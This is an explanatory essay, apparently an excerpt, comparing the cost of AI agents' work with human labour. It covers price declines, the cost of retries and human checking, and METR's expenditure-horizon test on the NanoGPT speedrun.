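Much of the disagreement comes from treating three different quantities as the cost of an agent's work. Ord's method uses the most an agent may spend on any one task, while Redwood Research mainly uses what the agent spends on the tasks it solves. The third quantity is what a buyer pays for all runs, including failed ones.

An agent might have a limit of $20 per task because some longer tasks need that much. Say it attempts ten tasks that would each take a person two hours. It solves five for $2 each, gives wrong answers to two after spending $5 on each, and spends the full $20 on each of the other three without solving them. Dividing the limit by two hours gives $10 an hour, while the successful runs cost $1 an hour. The buyer pays $80 in total for five solved tasks, which would have taken a person ten hours, so the work costs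 $8 an hour.

With a limit of $3, the same agent would still solve the five tasks, and the bill would be at most $25, or $2.50 an hour. But the lower limit would stop the agent from solving the longer, more expensive tasks that contribute to its measured horizon. A buyer can therefore get close to the low cost of the successful runs only if a tight limit cuts off failing runs without cutting off too many that would have succeeded.

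## When an agent is cheaper than a person: falling prices, failed attempts and large budgets

A buyer who finds an agent too expensive can also wait for the price to fall. Jean-Stanislas Denain of the research group Epoch AI replied to Ord with this point in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (Epoch AI, 2026). Denain agreed that new abilities are often expensive to use at first. But every model in Ord's analysis was among the best available when it came out, so the analysis doesn't show how soon the same ability became cheaper. Denain estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls very roughly five- to tenfold a year.

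### How long a high price lasts

Denain's main example is FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27%. In December, GPT-5.2 on a low reasoning setting reached the same score with about 5 million. Its tokens cost more, so the dollar cost fell only about threefold. A threefold fall in eight months is equivalent to about fivefold in a year, which is the bottom of Denain's range.

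The cost is falling because developers train small models to imitate the reasoning of large ones, providers find cheaper ways to run models, newer models often reason more concisely, and hardware improves.

Suppose an agent costs R times as much as a person, and the price of its ability falls by a factor of f each year. It reaches the human rate after

ln R / ln f

years. The most expensive agent in Ord's analysis, o3, cost $350 an hour against $120 for a person, so R is 2.9. If prices fall fivefold a year, the agent reaches parity in eight months. If they fall tenfold, it takes less than six. Ord's $350 also rests on a doubtful price estimate, so there may have been no gap to close.

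Ord predicts that the delay will grow, whereas a constant delay of six to eight months would matter little to a long-range forecast. For the delay to grow, each new frontier model must start further above the human rate than the last. If R grows by a factor of g each year, the delay lengthens by ln g / ln f years annually. For example, if the hourly cost of the best agents doubled every 262 days, as it would if task costs grew as the horizon to the power 1.5, the delay would lengthen by five to seven months a year. If the hourly cost of new agents stays level, the delay doesn't grow.

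Denain gives two reasons to expect prices to fall more slowly in future. Models below a certain size may not make good general agents, however developers train them. Small models that imitate larger ones also tend to be brittle and to do better on benchmarks than on other tasks, so the price of useful work may be falling more slowly than the price of a given benchmark score.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) measured the decline in *The Price of Progress*, using prices from April 2024 to November 2025. Among models that offered the best value when they appeared, the price of a given score fell 5.3-fold a year on a test of graduate-level science and 11.7-fold on competition mathematics. It fell 4.7-fold a year on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix real software issues. That benchmark is the closest of the three to METR's tasks, but the estimate is based on 13 data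 points, and its 90% confidence interval runs from a 32-fold fall to a price rise of nearly 50%.

When all models are included, not just the best-value ones, the price of a given software score fell only 1.6-fold a year. At that rate, an agent's price would take more than two years to fall from $350 an hour to $120. On the science test, however, prices fell 31-fold a year for the highest scores and only 1.7-fold for the lowest. If agents follow the same pattern, prices will fall fastest for the newest abilities, which are the ones Ord is worried about.

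### Why record performance still gets more expensive

In the same data, Gundlach and colleagues found that running whichever model held the record on each benchmark became 3 to 18 times more expensive per year. The questions stayed the same, so longer tasks can't explain the increase. Later record-holders were larger models that reasoned at greater length. A fixed level of ability can therefore become much cheaper while each new record costs more.

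This supports Ord's general picture, although each benchmark has only five to seven record-holders and the analysis doesn't compare their costs with human pay. Spending also matters more in some subjects than in others. On the science test, progress at a fixed cost was about half as fast as progress overall. The record-holders improved only 12% faster in software and 14% faster in mathematics than the best-value models did after adjustment for cost. Higher spending therefore seems to explain little of the progress in software, where most of METR's tasks come from, though the software data are limited.

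In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute studied how much more models achieve with more tokens. They gave models budgets of 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt on five benchmarks and added results from two cybersecurity tests. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens increased FrontierMath scores by about 12 percentage points on average. On SWE-Bench Pro, a harder software benchmark, raising it from 16 million to 30 million added only 0.3 points.

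Newer models in the study improved mainly by solving harder tasks and solving them more reliably. They also used fewer tokens per solved task on four of the six benchmarks in that analysis, but FrontierMath was not one of the four. Denain's example shows an almost ninefold drop in tokens on FrontierMath. The two results are compatible because Denain's comparison used GPT-5.2 on a low reasoning setting, whereas the institute ran every model with high effort and a large budget, on only 12 of the problems. New models can make old tasks much cheaper, but a buyer may have to choose a cheaper setting to get the saving.

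Prices from late 2026 show both trends within a few weeks. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), an article by a firm that benchmarks AI models, reports that in late September Google's Argon cost $3.98 per task at standard prices and scored 53 on the firm's index. Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) reports that by mid-November Google's newest model, Neon, scored 61 at $6.44 per task. Google's Carbon, less than seven weeks older, scored 60 at $7.76. On a lower reasoning setting, Neon also scored 60, for less than half Carbon's price. Raising Neon's score from 60 to 61 therefore increased its cost per task by at least two-thirds.

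Used as coding agents, Neon ($6.86 per task), Claude Opus 5.5 ($12.61) and Claude Fable 5.2 ($15.47) got nearly the same score. So a high price for an ability may last only until a competitor offers it for less. These figures can't be converted to hourly costs without knowing how long a person would need for the tasks. Artificial Analysis revised its index more than once in 2026, which makes comparisons between months less certain.

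### The cost of failed attempts

Cheaper tokens lower the cost of an attempt, but a buyer also pays for failed attempts. If every attempt has the same independent chance of success, the average cost per success is the cost of one attempt divided by that chance. Erol and colleagues introduced this measure as "cost-of-pass", and METR lists it in a review of ways to measure agents' abilities.

On tasks longer than an agent's horizon, the answer depends heavily on how quickly its success rate falls. In Ord's earlier model, where the risk of failure is constant, an agent with a 50% horizon of T completes a task of length t with probability

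P = (½)^(t/T)

On a task four times as long as its horizon, the agent must in effect win four coin tosses in a row, so it needs 16 attempts on average to succeed once. At ten times the horizon, it needs 1,024, so even very cheap agents would soon become more expensive than people as tasks get longer.

Hamilton (2026) reanalysed METR's data with a Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying survival times, in which the risk of failure can change as a task goes on. Written in terms of the horizon, it is

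P = (½)^((t/T)^k)

This is Ord's model when k equals 1. If k is below 1, the longer an agent has worked on a task without failing, the less likely it is to fail in the next minute. Hamilton found values of about 0.6 to 0.9 for the leading models and 0.37 for people. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord puts k at around 0.6 for most models.

On a task four times as long as the agent's 50% time horizon, a k of 0.6 gives a success rate of about 20%, or five attempts per success. A k of 0.9 gives about 11 attempts per success, and METR's logistic curve, with the slope implied by its original paper, gives four.

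| Task length, as a multiple of the 50% horizon | Attempts per success, constant risk | Weibull curve, k = 0.6 | METR's logistic curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 2.9 | 2.8 |
| 4 | 16 | 4.9 | 4.3 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 16 | 8 |

Hamilton's curve is a stretched exponential, which falls more slowly than Ord's original model but eventually faster than any power law. Ord has mistakenly suggested that success on this curve falls off as a power law, which would make it more practical to keep retrying very long tasks. METR's logistic curve does have a power-law tail. Hamilton found that the two curves fit the data about equally well, with each doing better for seven models, so the data don't show whether a task at ten times the horizon needs 8 attempts or 16.

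All these figures assume that after a failure, a second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first, which is often untrue. In METR's tests, the tasks near GPT-5's horizon split about evenly into ones it always solved, ones it always failed and ones it sometimes solved. Suppose a buyer has 30 such tasks, ten of each kind, and the agent solves the third kind half the time. The first round takes 30 attempts and solves 15 tasks, or two attempts per success. The second round takes 15 attempts and solves only 2.5 more tasks on average, or six attempts per success. The third takes ten attempts per success, because most of the remaining tasks are ones the agent never solves.

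METR ran each task only six times, so some of the tasks that an agent failed every time may be difficult rather than impossible. An agent with a 10% chance of solving a task would fail all six attempts more than half the time. But a buyer would have trouble telling such a task from an impossible one, and would have to decide when to stop paying. Retrying is most worthwhile when an agent fails by bad luck, and the average success rate doesn't show how often that happens.

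### The cost of checking

Retries are useful only if a person or test can identify which attempt succeeded. McFadyen and colleagues let their models submit many answers to each problem. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, the extra submissions raised the success rate by 25 percentage points when the models received feedback on whether each answer was right, and by 9 when they didn't. On SWE-Bench Pro, the gains were 16 points with feedback and 13 without. Even the lower figures count a problem as solved if any submission was correct, so a buyer would still need to find the correct one.

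If a person checks every attempt, the cost can easily exceed the cost of the agent. Let a be the cost of one attempt and r the cost of checking it, both as fractions of what a person would charge to do the task. The cost per success, relative to the human cost, is (a + r) / P. The agent is therefore cheaper only when

a + r < P

This assumes independent attempts and a checker who catches every mistake.

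A task that takes a person eight hours at $120 an hour costs $960. Suppose an agent with a two-hour horizon makes five attempts at it. If each attempt costs 3% of the person's cost, the share Redwood Research found for successful runs near the horizon, the five cost about $145. An hour of checking per attempt brings the total to about $745, so the agent is cheaper. With two hours of checking per attempt, the total is about $1,345 and the person is cheaper, even if tokens are free, because the checking alone costs $1,200.

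On tasks at its horizon, the same agent succeeds half the time, so it would still be cheaper than a person if checking took up to 47% of the time needed to do the task. For tasks four times as long, the limit is about 17% on Hamilton's curve and 3% on Ord's original model. Falling prices can raise this limit only slightly, but a longer horizon raises it by making success more likely. Software with good automatic tests needs much less human checking than a legal opinion, so agents may become cheaper than people at very different times in the two fields.

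Checking along the way can also reduce the cost of repeated attempts. If the eight-hour task splits into four two-hour stages, and a test shows whether each has succeeded, the agent needs two attempts per stage on average. Those eight short attempts cost about as much as two full attempts, instead of five. However, METR designs its tasks so that they don't split easily into independent pieces. Its example of a typical long task is debugging a complex system in which every fix reveals new problems.

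### What large budgets buy

The tasks discussed so far have a clear end, which the agent either reaches or doesn't. Much valuable work has no such end, and more money can always buy a further improvement. In July 2026 METR proposed a measure for this kind of work called the expenditure horizon, the budget at which an agent and a person achieve the same improvement. The agent is better value below that budget, and the person is better value above it.

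The measure is based on the assumption that agents make quick gains at first and then slow down, while people keep progressing. METR compares this to picking apples. An agent that can reach only the lower branches may pick those apples more cheaply than a person, but sending it back to the same tree brings in few more. This is another reason doubling the number of attempts may not double the results.

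METR tested the idea on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible on eight graphics processors. Since May 2024, contestants have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes. METR interviewed two prolific contributors, who estimated that six of their improvements had taken about 140 hours and saved 9.8% in total. METR used this and an AI model's estimates of the effort behind other entries to estimate that each 1% speedup takes about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

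Six AI models then worked on the record from March 2026, with budgets of up to $10,000 each. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, so their expenditure horizons were zero. The other four had horizons of $600 to $3,300. Opus 4.8 did best, with a final speedup of about 1.5%. GPT-5.5 reached about 1% and had a horizon of $2,300. METR estimates that $10,000 of human labour would have produced a 4% speedup.

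The speedrun's maintainer would have accepted about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and half of GPT-5.5's, and rejected the rest mainly because it was fitted too closely to the contest's exact target. On that basis, Opus 4.8's run produced about $2,250 worth of human work and GPT-5.5's about $1,250. These agents were cost-effective at small budgets but poor value at the full budget, even though agents can be far cheaper than people on tasks they can finish.

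The expenditure horizon depends heavily on the estimated cost of human progress. If human work costs $1,000 per 1% speedup, Opus 4.8's horizon shrinks to $120. If it costs $10,000, the horizon grows to $14,400, which is more than the run's maximum budget. The true human cost may well be above $2,500. One contributor spent around 500 hours over the year thinking about ideas and discussing them, and METR didn't assign that time to particular records. Spread over that person's 18 records, it would come to about 28 hours each, more than the 23 hours that the six improvements took on average.

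METR's setup also made the agents expensive to run. The agents had constant access to 32 graphics processors, and experiments made up about 70–90% of the cost of most runs. Human contributors mostly experimented on a single processor, and METR left their small computing costs out of the comparison. METR expects that a more efficient setup would cut the agents' costs, but doubts that it would change their horizons dramatically or raise the largest speedup they could reach.

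The July results don't cover GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4 Neon, and The Decoder noted that the newest models could change the findings. If agents come to beat people at every budget, the two curves will no longer cross and the expenditure horizon will have no finite value. METR suggests then comparing the cost of reaching the same result with an agent and with a person.

METR also tested only agents working alone. It expects a person who uses agents well to get more for the same money than either could separately, but it has not measured this, and some earlier evidence suggests that AI help can make people less productive. In the speedrun, a person could let an agent make the cheap early gains and take over when its progress slowed, so an agent that is poor value for a whole $10,000 project could still reduce the project's cost.
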